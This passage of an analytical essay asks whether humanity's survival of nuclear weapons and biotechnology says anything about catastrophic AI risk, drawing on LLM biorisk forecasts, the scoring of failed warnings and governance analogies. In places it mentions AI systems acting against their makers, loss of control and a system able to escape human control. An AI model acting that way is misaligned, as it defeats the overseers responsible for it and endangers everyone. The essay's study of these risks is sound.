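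These curves are a limited guide to engineered pandemics. They describe the sizes of natural outbreaks, whereas the rate of human-caused outbreaks depends on laboratories and attackers. Human-caused outbreaks may also differ in size. A natural virus that kills its host quickly has less chance to spread, which usually limits how deadly and contagious it can be at once. Rees and Pinker note that in 2011 two research groups made a flu virus both more virulent and more transmissible, so people can sometimes get around this limit. An attacker could also choose when and where to release a pathogen. But most past attackers have been incompetent, and many pathogens suited to a weapon do not spread from person to person. Righetti assumes that only about one in five attacks with an engineered virus would cause an epidemic. His central estimate for such an epidemic is 2.5 million deaths, with a range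 from 100,000 to 10 million.

### Forecasts of the effect of AI

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) conducted the main survey on how AI might change the rate, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. Between December 2024 and February 2025, they asked 46 experts in biosecurity or laboratory biology and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then asked how those estimates would change if large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, reached various levels of ability.

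The median expert gave a baseline of 0.3 percent, which rose to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected AI to do this after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The median forecast was 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. In that scenario, it fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies also kept their most capable models closed and guarded them against misuse, and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

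We can't conclude that experts now put the risk at 1.5 percent, because they may have assumed that a model able to pass the test could also help a beginner in a real laboratory, and a later trial cast doubt on that. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half could use the internet, and half could also use LLMs from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 6.6 percent of the internet-only group completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2 percent of the LLM group.

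Before the results came out, Parry and colleagues had asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict them. The median predictions were 12 percent without LLMs and 27 percent with them. The virologists overestimated the most. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their forecast of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. (This survey also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage.)

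The small change seems about right. The success rates correspond to roughly five people in one group and four in the other, so the trial would probably have missed even a doubling. It also tested only models from the summer of 2025. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that people with limited training have performed at or above expert level on computer-based biology tasks with the help of LLMs. If a repeat of the trial found that LLMs made novices five times as likely to succeed, Parry and colleagues' median forecaster would raise the estimate from 0.3 to 0.7 percent.

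Righetti estimated a narrower risk, that an individual or very small group would engineer a virus and cause an epidemic. He multiplied the number of capable people by the share who would try in a given year and the chance that an attack would become an epidemic. The result was 0.15 percent a year, with a 90 percent range from 0.02 to 1.4 percent. If AI could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning, the number of capable people would rise from about 89,000 to nearly a million, and the annual risk would rise to about 1 percent without new safeguards. The range for that figure is 0.15 to 13 percent, so its low end matches his original estimate.

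All these numbers rest on judgement, and the people who supplied them may not be typical. *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, a forum post, reports that only 3 percent of the roughly 1,500 experts invited to the 2025 survey completed it. Agreement on the median also hides wide disagreement. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a factor of 200. In late 2025, a crowd forecast on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* gave a 7 percent chance that bioengineering would cause a high-consequence event before 2030. That is about 1.7 percent a year, but the forecast includes diseases of animals and plants.

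If the chance of a large human-caused epidemic had been a constant 0.3 percent a year since 1973, there would have been a 15 percent chance of at least one and a 1 percent chance of two or more. The origins of the 1977 influenza and COVID-19 are disputed, but someone who is sure that people caused both should find 0.3 percent too low, unless laboratories have become much safer.

### How much of the record resembles the present

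Suppose the risk is proportional to the number of people able to cause an epidemic, and that this number has doubled every ten years since 1973. A year in the mid-1970s then carried about a fortieth of today's risk, and the 53 years since 1973 provide only as much evidence about today's annual rate as 14 years at the current level of risk. Even if nobody has caused a large epidemic in that time, the 95 percent upper bound on today's rate is 21 percent. Starting the count earlier would barely help, because at this growth rate even an infinitely long record would be equivalent to only 14.4 years at the current level of risk. The ten-year doubling time is only an illustration, but any steady growth in the number of capable people limits the value of the early years in the same way.

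If AI changed the danger when o3 matched the virologists, only about 20 months of experience count. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of nearly two large human-caused epidemics a year. Those months also cannot show whether the experts' baseline of 0.3 percent a year or their higher forecast of 1.5 percent is closer to the truth. The chance of no such epidemic in 20 months is 99.5 percent under the baseline and 97.5 percent under the higher forecast, a likelihood ratio of 1.02.

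## What failed predictions of catastrophe say about later warnings

The prediction version of the argument from survival depends on how well forecasters have done. Many of the warnings it cites are too vague to score. Hans Morgenthau, for example, put no date on the third world war he expected, so a year without that war could not prove him wrong. But some forecasters gave a deadline, a probability or both.

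### Warnings with a deadline

In his 1960 speech *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, the novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow said governments could agree to restrict nuclear weapons, starting with a ban on tests, and accept some risk. If they did not, he said, it was certain that the arms race would accelerate, China and several other states would have bombs within six years, and "within, at the most, ten years, some of those bombs are going off".

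China tested a bomb in 1964, but no further state is known to have acquired one by the end of 1966. By the end of 1970, no nuclear weapon had exploded outside a test. Snow had reasoned that if enough states make enough weapons, some will eventually explode through accident, folly or madness. That is true of any steady risk, but we can't infer a date from it. At 1 percent a year, the chance of an explosion within ten years is under 10 percent. For the ten-year chance to reach 99 percent, the annual chance would have to be about 37 percent.

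Bertrand Russell's 1963 odds of three to one against humanity surviving the century ran out at the end of 2000.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, several experts warned of nuclear terrorist attacks, but none has happened. The Harvard political scientist Graham Allison argued in a 2004 book that such an attack on America was inevitable if Washington kept its existing policies. New Paradigms Forum quotes him as calling it "more likely than not in the decade ahead". William Perry, a former defence secretary, gave even odds for the same decade. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin told Congress that the chance of a terrorist nuclear explosion in the next year was 20 percent, or perhaps 10.

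For *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, Lugar (2005) surveyed 85 specialists. Their median estimate of the probability of "an attack involving a nuclear explosion occurring somewhere in the world" was 10 percent for the next five years and 20 percent for the next ten. Four respondents put the ten-year probability at 100 percent. The median estimate was 40 percent that a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material, would affect a major part of a city within ten years, but neither event happened in that period.

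The survey was most clearly wrong about the spread of nuclear weapons. Its median forecast was four new nuclear states within ten years and six within twenty. The twenty years ended in 2025 with at most one, North Korea, which first tested a weapon in 2006 and may already have had one at the time of the survey. Only three of the 63 specialists who answered the twenty-year question had predicted fewer than two.

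*World at Risk*, the December 2008 report of a commission chaired by former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent, judged it "more likely than not" that terrorists would use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013 unless the world acted decisively. It considered a biological attack more likely than a nuclear one. No mass-casualty attack of either kind followed.

Whether the forecast failed depends on what counts as an attack, much as the bet between Rees and Pinker depended on how to settle where COVID-19 came from. In the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings*, commissioner Henry Sokolski said that the underlying government estimate could cover a "single letter bomb that might kill one or several people". In 2013 two people separately mailed letters containing the poison ricin to President Obama. Nobody died, but the letters might count as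 attacks under a broad definition. However, a forecast that includes such small attacks is less of a warning of catastrophe.

### How much a failed warning should cost

The median specialist in the Lugar survey gave a dirty-bomb attack a 25 percent chance within five years, which left a 75 percent chance that none would happen. Late in 2009 a writer at Arms Control Wonk (2009) suggested that 2010 would have to be a terrible year for the survey's five-year estimates to be valid, but this treats the estimates as predictions that attacks would happen. The absence of an attack is evidence against such a forecast only relative to one that gave an attack a lower probability.

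Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 50 percent chance and a rival gives it 5 percent. The first has then given a probability of 0.5 to the event not happening, and the rival 0.95. If it doesn't happen, the likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, so someone who had trusted them equally should now favour the rival by almost two to one. After three independent failures with the same forecasts, the odds fall to 0.53 cubed, or about 0.15, which is nearly seven to one against the first forecaster.

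| Probability given to the event | Odds against a 5% rival after one failure | After three independent failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 20% | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| 75% | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.000001 |

The median Lugar respondent, who gave a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, loses little credibility when it does not happen. Russell, who gave 75 percent, loses a lot, and Snow loses almost all of his if by certainty he meant 99 percent. About twelve failed warnings of 10 percent damage credibility as much as one of 50 percent.

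If the event had happened, the forecaster who gave it 50 percent would have gained on the rival who gave it 5 percent by a factor of ten. So a forecaster who always gives 50 percent is still slightly ahead of one who always gives 5 percent when the events happen only one time in four.

What a failed prediction shows also depends on which rival estimate it is compared with. *Framing the Questions* lists several estimates of the risk of nuclear terrorism besides those of Allison, Perry and Garwin. David Albright, who studies nuclear proliferation, put it at less than 1 percent over ten years, and John Mueller at less than one in a million per attempt. Arms Control Wonk (2007) pointed out that Garwin's 20 percent a year compounds to nearly 90 percent over a decade. If he had meant that rate to hold for the whole decade, ten years without an attack would have cut the odds favoring his estimate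 over Albright's from even to about 0.11. But those years can't show whether Albright or Mueller was closer to the truth, because both expected no attack.

### Three warnings about the same missing attack

The forecasts from Allison's book, the Lugar survey and the Graham–Talent commission aren't three independent failures, so they don't justify multiplying by 0.53 three times. Allison was one of Lugar's respondents and one of the nine members of the Graham–Talent commission, formally the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism. Even without this overlap in people, the forecasts covered many of the same years, so the absence of an attack in those years counts as one piece of evidence, however many people expected an attack.

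Repetition can make a single warning look like many. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024) catalogued later works that cite the Lugar survey. One of them, a thesis on measuring radioactivity in people's lungs, repeats the survey's estimate that the risk of some attack with a weapon of mass destruction was as high as 50 percent over five years. A reader who found that estimate in several such works might mistake it for a consensus.

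On the other hand, one person's failed predictions can be independent of each other. In 2018 Allison gave better than even odds of a successful nuclear terrorist attack in the decade that began in 2015. That decade hardly overlaps with the one after his book, so the two are close to separate tests of the same view. If his view implied a 50 percent chance of an attack in each decade and a rival view implied 5 percent, two decades without an attack cut the odds of his view against the rival to about 0.28 times their starting value.

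### Warnings that might have prevented the event

Snow, Allison and the commission all made their warnings conditional on governments failing to act. Critics told Allison that an attack could not be both inevitable and preventable. The two claims are consistent if "inevitable" means inevitable under existing policies, but the condition makes the forecast harder to evaluate. A warning may lead to precautions that prevent the disaster, and afterwards it looks the same as a false alarm.

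In the article *Nuclear Terrorism*, Allison (2018) revisited his earlier forecast and wrote that the decimation of al-Qaeda, the nuclear deal with Iran and a series of summits on nuclear security had helped prevent "the future we feared".

The scoring method can allow for this. Suppose we think it equally likely that governments did or did not do what a warning demanded. The forecaster put the chance of no attack at 95 percent if they acted and 50 percent if they didn't, which averages to 72.5 percent. If a rival gave 95 percent either way, the ratio of the forecaster's probability to the rival's is 0.76, compared with 0.53 if we knew governments hadn't acted. The warning therefore loses about half as much credibility.

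To tell whether precautions prevented a predicted catastrophe, we need evidence that the danger was real and that the precautions reduced it. We have both for the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would deplete it. British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, governments agreed to restrict the gases in 1987, and the layer eventually began to recover. The hole was evidence of the danger, and the recovery is evidence that the restrictions reduced it.

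The "millennium bug" is a less clear case. Programmers feared that computers that stored years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000, and they spent years repairing them. Few serious failures followed. The fault was real, but countries that spent much less on repairs, such as Italy, also had few problems. This suggests some of the alarm was excessive, although those countries benefited from software that others had already fixed.

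There is good evidence of precautions against nuclear terrorism. Lugar reported that the United States and Russia had destroyed 6,624 warheads under the programme he co-founded. In *For Security's Sake* (2018), Matthew Bunn noted that more states had abandoned nuclear weapons programmes than possessed nuclear weapons. That may also help explain why Lugar's specialists overestimated the number of new nuclear states. These facts show that terrorists had fewer opportunities, but not that any group would otherwise have succeeded.

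In his later forecast, Allison argued that failures and structural changes, as numerous as the precautions, were pushing the risk back up. This is a further reason for doubt, because one might expect him to lower his estimate for the second decade if precautions had made the first one safe. He could credit new precautions for the second quiet decade as well, but if every quiet decade is taken as proof that prevention worked and none lowers the next estimate, no run of quiet decades can count against his view.

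In January 2010, the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism (2010) repeated its assessment and gave the American government a failing grade for its readiness to respond to a biological attack. Although the grade was more about limiting casualties than preventing an attack, it makes it hard to argue that decisive action had removed the danger.

Snow got part of what he asked for. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop all nuclear tests except those underground. But the combined American and Soviet arsenals nearly doubled during the 1960s. Most of the arms race went ahead without the explosion that he thought it would make certain.

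Cases where a warning prevented a disaster support the competence version of the argument from survival and undermine the prediction version. People were safe because they took the warning seriously, so their safety is a poor reason to ignore the next one.

### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

The best way to avoid choosing forecasts with hindsight is to record many of them in advance and score them all. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, does this on a small scale. It reports forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997, for periods of up to 25 years. Participants estimated the chance that each of about twenty countries would declare itself a nuclear power and test a weapon. In 1997, participants also estimated the chances of border changes and secessions.

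Four of the 1988 participants and 11 of the 1997 participants specialized in nuclear weapons or their spread. Nine of the 1997 group specialized in border disputes or secession. The others were highly educated generalists.

The researchers scored each forecast by squaring the difference between its probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. For comparison, they also scored an imaginary forecaster who knew what share of the events would happen and gave that share as the probability for every event.

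| Topic and period | Share that happened | Always giving that share | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| New nuclear powers, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| New nuclear powers, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Borders and secession, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders and secession, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
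| Borders and secession, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

On nuclear weapons, the specialists did well even over 25 years. They gave an average probability of 72 percent when a country became a declared nuclear power and 9 percent when it didn't, while the others gave 52 and 13 percent. When specialists gave a probability above 50 percent, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the others. But most of the specialists' correct warnings must concern India, Pakistan and North Korea, the only countries on the list that qualified as declared nuclear powers, so those warnings are far from independent.

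The researchers had expected specialists to exaggerate dangers in their own field. Specialists did overestimate the spread of nuclear weapons over 25 years, but by less than non-specialists did. On borders and secession, specialists had no advantage, and both groups tended to underestimate change, so forecasters did not always err towards alarm. Errors on these topics also grew 2.5 times as fast with time as errors on nuclear weapons.

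In 1997 the researchers also asked for the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat:

| Period | Nuclear specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

A steady risk of about 0.5 percent a year gives 5 percent over ten years, 12 percent over 25 and 40 percent over a hundred, which is close to the specialists' averages. The others' estimates were less consistent, since 13 percent over ten years would imply 29 percent over 25 at a steady rate, but they gave 18 percent.

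The specialists scored better because there was no nuclear war by 2022, but this is weak evidence that they understood the risk better. The likelihood ratio from their 25-year forecasts is 0.89/0.82, or about 1.09. As Tetlock and colleagues point out, nobody can tell whether the true risk over those years was 5 percent a year or a billion times smaller. Even at 5 percent a year, there was a 28 percent chance of no war over 25 years. If war had broken out by 2007, the specialists would have scored worse than everyone else.

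For rare disasters, the researchers therefore recommend a logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster by −ln(p), where p is the probability given to what happened. This penalty grows without limit as p approaches zero, whereas the squared score can never exceed 1 and so penalises only lightly a forecaster who dismisses a disaster that then occurs. The logarithmic score also matches the odds method, because the difference between two forecasters' scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between them.

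Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were small, that participants spent about a minute on each country, and that the scale had no values between 0 and 10 percent. They also chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. The study is good evidence that some 25-year forecasts contain useful information, but it provides much less evidence about sudden catastrophes.

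### Hand-picked lists

Scott Alexander objects to any argument that starts from a list of false alarms. One false alarm shows only that false alarms happen, and anyone who looks for more will find them, however common or rare they are. Using such a list to discount later warnings would require evidence that false alarms outnumber real dangers that people ignored, and he doubts that anyone has produced it. The dangers that people worried too little about include tobacco, leaded petrol and the tensions in Europe before the First World War.

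He admits that people who worry about AI make the same kind of argument. They often cite the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The example shows that experts can wrongly call something impossible, but not how often they do.

The best reply is that Snow, Russell, Perry and Garwin were intelligent and well informed, yet all erred in the same direction, which needs an explanation. Ben Landau-Taylor's is that people mistake a possible catastrophe for an imminent one, and Snow's speech fits this. Another possible explanation is that people who want action have a reason to overstate the danger. Snow told scientists they had "a moral imperative to say what they know", even if it made them unpopular.

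Selection explains part of the pattern, since lists of failed forecasters leave out Albright and Mueller. It doesn't explain the Lugar survey's forecasts of new nuclear states, where almost all the respondents were wrong in the same direction. So Alexander is right that anecdotes can't establish a general error rate, but there is evidence of a bias towards alarm on particular topics.

A fair sample should also include warnings that came true. In 1887 Friedrich Engels predicted a world war in which eight to ten million soldiers would fight, with the devastation of the Thirty Years' War compressed into three or four years. The First World War lasted just over four years and killed roughly eight to ten million soldiers. The politicians and novelists who expected a second world war to destroy civilisation were right that the war would come, though civilisation survived it. In 1999, two years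 before the attacks of 11 September, an American commission on national security warned that attacks would probably kill Americans on American soil in the next quarter-century, possibly in large numbers.

In September 2019 a board convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a fast-moving respiratory pandemic that could kill 50 to 80 million people. COVID-19 began within months, though it killed fewer. One of Tetlock's participants wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were "on the edge of declaring" themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea tested one in 2006.

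These examples are also hand-picked, so they don't show how often warnings come true, but they do disprove the claim that predictions of disaster always fail. The list could not include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to compile it. A failed extinction forecast still counts against the view behind it, as any failed forecast does.

Leaving a few successful warnings off the record can greatly change how much weight the next one deserves. Suppose we know only that a certain kind of forecaster gives disasters a 50 percent chance, and we think it equally likely that half of those disasters happen or that only 5 percent do. We should then give the next predicted disaster a 27.5 percent chance. After three independent failed warnings, the estimate falls to 11 percent. If the record also includes one warning that came true, the estimate is 32 percent, so omitting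 that success cuts it by about two-thirds. Further failures would lower the estimate, but never below 5 percent, because even on the more sceptical view one such warning in twenty comes true.

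## How far the record carries over to AI

The argument from survival needs its fourth premise, that AI is relevantly similar to the technologies people have already survived, to reach a conclusion about AI. Without that premise, even an exact figure for the annual risk of nuclear war would apply only to nuclear war.

### Choosing a reference class

An insurer estimates how likely a young driver is to crash by looking at past accidents among similar drivers. Those drivers are the reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate a probability for a new case. The insurer could use everyone in the driver's city, or only people of her age with the same kind of car. For car accidents, the choice matters fairly little. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor suggest in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that estimates might vary by about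 20 percent.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human extinction by AI has no usable reference class. Forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed large numbers of people. None of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. Philip Tetlock is more hopeful about forecasting events that look unique. A Greek exit from the euro had no precedent in 2015, but he pointed out that it could also be grouped with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements, and forced currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that extinction by AI resembles past events far less than a Greek exit did.

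The argument from survival uses dangerous technologies that people have lived with as its reference class. It makes more sense to count this class in technologies than in years, because AI is a new technology, not another year of an old one. That leaves only two members, nuclear weapons and genetic engineering, and even two is generous because both could still cause a catastrophe. If we count them as two trials without a catastrophe, Laplace's rule gives the third technology a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, and Jeffreys' prior gives it 17 percent. If we add eight other feared technologies that turned out not to be catastrophic, Laplace's rule gives 8 percent. With a hundred major inventions of every kind, it gives 1 percent. The estimate depends mostly on how many technologies are included.

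Narayanan and Kapoor criticize people who give high probabilities of doom, but their criticism applies equally to low estimates. If no past case is similar enough to AI to support an estimate of 10 percent, the nuclear decades can't support an estimate of 0.1 percent. Their own view, that AI will resemble electricity or the internet, also depends on a choice of reference class. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that they are too quick to infer from AI's gradual effects that it is continuous with past technologies, since those effects may be gradual only at first.

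### Danger that accumulates and danger in passing

A state risk accumulates for as long as a situation lasts, while a transition risk, or step risk, arises once, during the change from one situation to another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom appears to have introduced the distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, according to the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*. *State vs. step risk* gives asteroid impacts as an example of a state risk and calls AI perhaps the clearest example of a transition risk. Nuclear war is mostly a state risk, because each year with armed missiles adds some danger. Many doom arguments about AI concern a single transition, from a world in which people are the most capable agents to one in which they are not.

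For a state risk with annual rate r, the chance of catastrophe within T years is 1 − exp(−rT). A transition risk has a single probability, q, however long people wait before the transition. The transition cannot cause a catastrophe before it begins, whether q is 1 percent or 50 percent. The likelihood ratio is therefore one, so the quiet years before the transition are no evidence about q.

Applying the nuclear estimate of 0.6 percent a year to AI would wrongly make caution look like the cause of the danger. The chance of catastrophe would be about 6 percent if the passage came in ten years, but 26 percent if governments held it off for fifty years to make it safer.

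Nuclear weapons once posed a transition risk too. Before the first test explosion in July 1945, physicists considered whether the heat might ignite the atmosphere, and Enrico Fermi jokingly offered bets on whether the fire would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* notes that Hans Bethe had already calculated that such a fire was almost certainly impossible. The atmosphere did not ignite, but that outcome is only about twice as probable if the danger had been 1 percent as if it had been 50 percent, and the 81 years since then add no evidence about that risk. Bethe's calculation was much better evidence than survival because it concerned how the fire would have to spread.

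The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, also by Narayanan and Kapoor, draws a related distinction between speculative risks, which may be zero and which research could show to be zero, and risks that research cannot settle in advance. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course or not, and further measurements settled the question. If the chance of nuclear war in the next decade is 10 percent, however, no measurement taken today could remove most of the uncertainty about whether it will happen. Narayanan and Kapoor think catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of its makers or users with disastrous results, is more like the asteroid. Calling a risk speculative does not mean it is small, because research might also show it to be large.

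The line between the two kinds of risk isn't sharp. Some dangers from AI accumulate, such as the danger that it could help someone make a pathogen. Bostrom allows that superintelligence may arrive through many small advances instead of one launch. If the transition consists of many steps that each carry the same risk, people can estimate that risk from the steps already taken. Ten steps without a catastrophe would give a 95 percent upper bound of 26 percent per step. But the early steps involved systems that could not have killed millions of people, so surviving them is weak evidence about the later ones.

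A low nuclear risk can even be a reason to delay AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes a model by Binder in which humanity faces a background hazard λ every year until it builds superintelligence, and then a one-off risk that falls as safety research advances. If s(t) is the chance of getting through a launch at time t, the chance of surviving both dangers is

exp(−λt) × s(t).

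The best time to launch AI is when the chance of a successful launch is growing at a proportional rate equal to the annual background risk of a catastrophe that ends civilisation. Suppose a launch today would carry a 10 percent risk, and a year of research would cut that to 9 percent. The chance of success would then rise from 90 to 91 percent, a proportional gain of about 1.1 percent. Waiting would be worthwhile if the background risk were 0.1 percent a year, but not if it were 2 percent. So the lower the background risk the nuclear record suggests, the less humanity risks by delaying AI.

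Bostrom's own paper is more favorable to launching superintelligence early because it considers only the interests of people now alive, who will die anyway. He compares humanity to a heart patient who must choose between dangerous surgery and a disease whose small daily risk accumulates. If people can expect another 40 years of life without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, an immediate launch raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. The 1,400 years is an assumption about medicine that nobody can currently test.

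### A shared factor

The record could still carry over to AI indirectly, through the competence version of the argument from survival. A small model shows how much that version could tell us about AI risk.

Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that humanity reliably manages dangerous technologies. If it does, each technology has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If it doesn't, there was a 50 percent chance of a nuclear catastrophe by now and a 20 percent chance of an engineered pandemic, and AI has a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. These numbers are illustrative.

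1. Before looking at the record, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.30, or 16 percent.
2. The chance of surviving both earlier technologies is 0.98 × 0.98, or 96 percent, if humanity is reliable, and 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 percent, if it isn't.
3. The likelihood ratio is 2.4, so the probability that humanity is reliable rises from 50 to 71 percent.
4. The chance of an AI catastrophe is now 0.71 × 0.02 + 0.29 × 0.30, or about 10 percent.

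The record therefore lowers the estimate by about a third. The table shows what happens if we change one assumption at a time.

| Change to the model | Odds that humanity is reliable | Chance of AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 to 1 | 10% |
| Nuclear catastrophe had a 90% chance if humanity is unreliable | 12 to 1 | 4% |
| Nuclear catastrophe had a 10% chance if humanity is unreliable | 1.3 to 1 | 14% |
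| The near misses are twice as probable if humanity is unreliable | 1.2 to 1 | 15% |
| A laboratory caused COVID-19, and we count it as the pandemic | 1 to 5 | 25% |
| AI risk does not depend on the shared factor | 2.4 to 1 | 16% |

Survival is most reassuring to someone who thinks an incompetent species would almost certainly have had a nuclear war. Someone who thinks even careless governments would probably have avoided one learns little from survival. In the last row, people learn just as much about humanity's competence, but this doesn't change their estimate of AI risk. Someone who gives even odds that the factor applies to AI should end up between the two results, at about 13 percent.

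The row about COVID-19 matters because Steven Pinker himself put the chance of a laboratory leak at 0.6. Weighting the two outcomes by that probability gives an AI estimate of about 19 percent, up from the model's initial 16 percent. Pinker would probably reject the inputs, and a leak of a natural virus is weaker evidence about engineered viruses. But under this model, the argument works only if premise 2 is true of biotechnology as well as nuclear weapons.

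The forum post *How good is humanity at coordination?*, by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, is a debate about this shared factor. He reports that people working on these risks who see the nuclear record as a mess of recklessness and near misses tend to put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at 40 to 80 percent, while those who see it as a success tend to say 1 to 10 percent.

Shlegeris belongs to the first camp. He concedes that he would have lost a bet on nuclear war in 1945, since he might have given only a 30 percent chance that nobody would fire a nuclear weapon. But he thinks he would have won bets on how recklessly governments would behave, such as whether one would build a "dead hand" system to retaliate automatically if its leaders were killed. He imagines giving 30 percent to several such things when an optimist would have given 5 percent. Each one that happened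 would favour his view by six to one, while the absence of nuclear war would favour even an optimist who had been certain of it by only a little over three to one. His opponents reply that the bet on nuclear war is the only one tied to what people care about, and that stories of recklessness tend to be exaggerated as they are retold. Both sides are estimating with hindsight what they would have said in 1945.

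In the comments, one optimist argues that if so many things went wrong and none became a disaster, some filter must be preventing disasters, even if nobody knows what it is. That inference is reasonable for nuclear weapons but much less useful for AI, because we can't check whether an unknown filter will work on a new technology. Another commenter assumes a 70 percent chance that everyone survives if humanity is competent and a 10 percent chance if it is less competent. Ordinary updating on survival then raises the probability that humanity is competent from 50 to 87.5 percent. The commenter gets only 52 percent from a self-sampling rule that counts just the people alive now, but that result depends on giving the less competent species a 70 percent chance of killing everyone, which the commenter considers far too high.

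Another dispute is whether governments become more competent as the stakes rise. The optimists in the post think governments neglect problems such as climate change because the stakes are lower, and would do better if survival were at risk. Shlegeris sees no sign that they did better on nuclear weapons. *A Parable of Elites and Takeoffs* makes a similar case by retelling the start of the nuclear age as a story about an invented country, whose leaders have years of warning from distinguished scientists and still fail to prevent an arms race.

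### What might have kept nuclear weapons in check

If we knew what prevented nuclear war, we could ask whether AI has a counterpart. Deterrence is the usual candidate, because a leader who fires first can expect to lose his own cities. But the threat of reprisal will not stop a developer from losing control of a system by mistake. The closest proposal for AI is "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a regime in which states would sabotage any rival's aggressive bid for dominance through AI. This might slow a race between governments that can see what the others are doing, but it would not help with a system that everyone wrongly believed to be safe.

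John Mueller gives the best reason to think this difference is unimportant. He argues, in a summary reproduced in *Notes on Atomic Obsession (2009)*, that nuclear weapons were not necessary to prevent a third world war. If he is right, the peace had other causes, and AI may not need a deterrent either. But the most likely other cause is that leaders did not want another world war, and that reluctance would not restrain people who think they are building a useful product.

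The number of actors also differs. After 81 years, nine states have nuclear weapons, largely because enriched uranium is hard to obtain. Kapoor and Narayanan, who argue against restricting access to AI, write in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that AI has no such physical bottleneck and that rivals can match the most advanced models within months. Supporters of the comparison can answer that the most capable systems still require enormous data centres and specialised chips. The speed at which rivals catch up matters more for misuse, which depends on how many people can get a capable model. The hardware requirement might matter more for loss of control, which might depend on the few organisations that build the first system able to escape human control.

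Scarce materials also make verification easier. Inspectors can measure uranium, and satellites can photograph missile silos. Even so, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has needed an international agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. Sam Altman of OpenAI and others have proposed a similar agency for AI, but AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* warns that people expect too much of this approach, because AI is a general-purpose technology. Inspectors could probably find large data centres, which are hard to hide, but it would be harder to establish what the computers inside were doing. A training method that needed less computing power could also put a dangerous system outside the rules, a problem the nuclear agreements did not face because the uranium needed for a bomb did not fall every year.

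Unlike hydrogen bombs, AI is sold to the public, so companies have a reason to release stronger systems quickly, and a government that slows them down gives up visible benefits. But companies also lose business when their products fail. Narayanan and Kapoor think nuclear power is a better comparison than nuclear weapons for accidents with otherwise benign AI. Countries raced to build bombs but not power stations, because a reactor accident mostly harms the country that was careless, and public opposition held the industry back. This is a good argument about AI in hospitals or banks, but it is weaker for an accident that would harm everyone, since the country that took the risk would suffer only part of the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that the United States and China have competed mainly to develop models, not to use them hastily.

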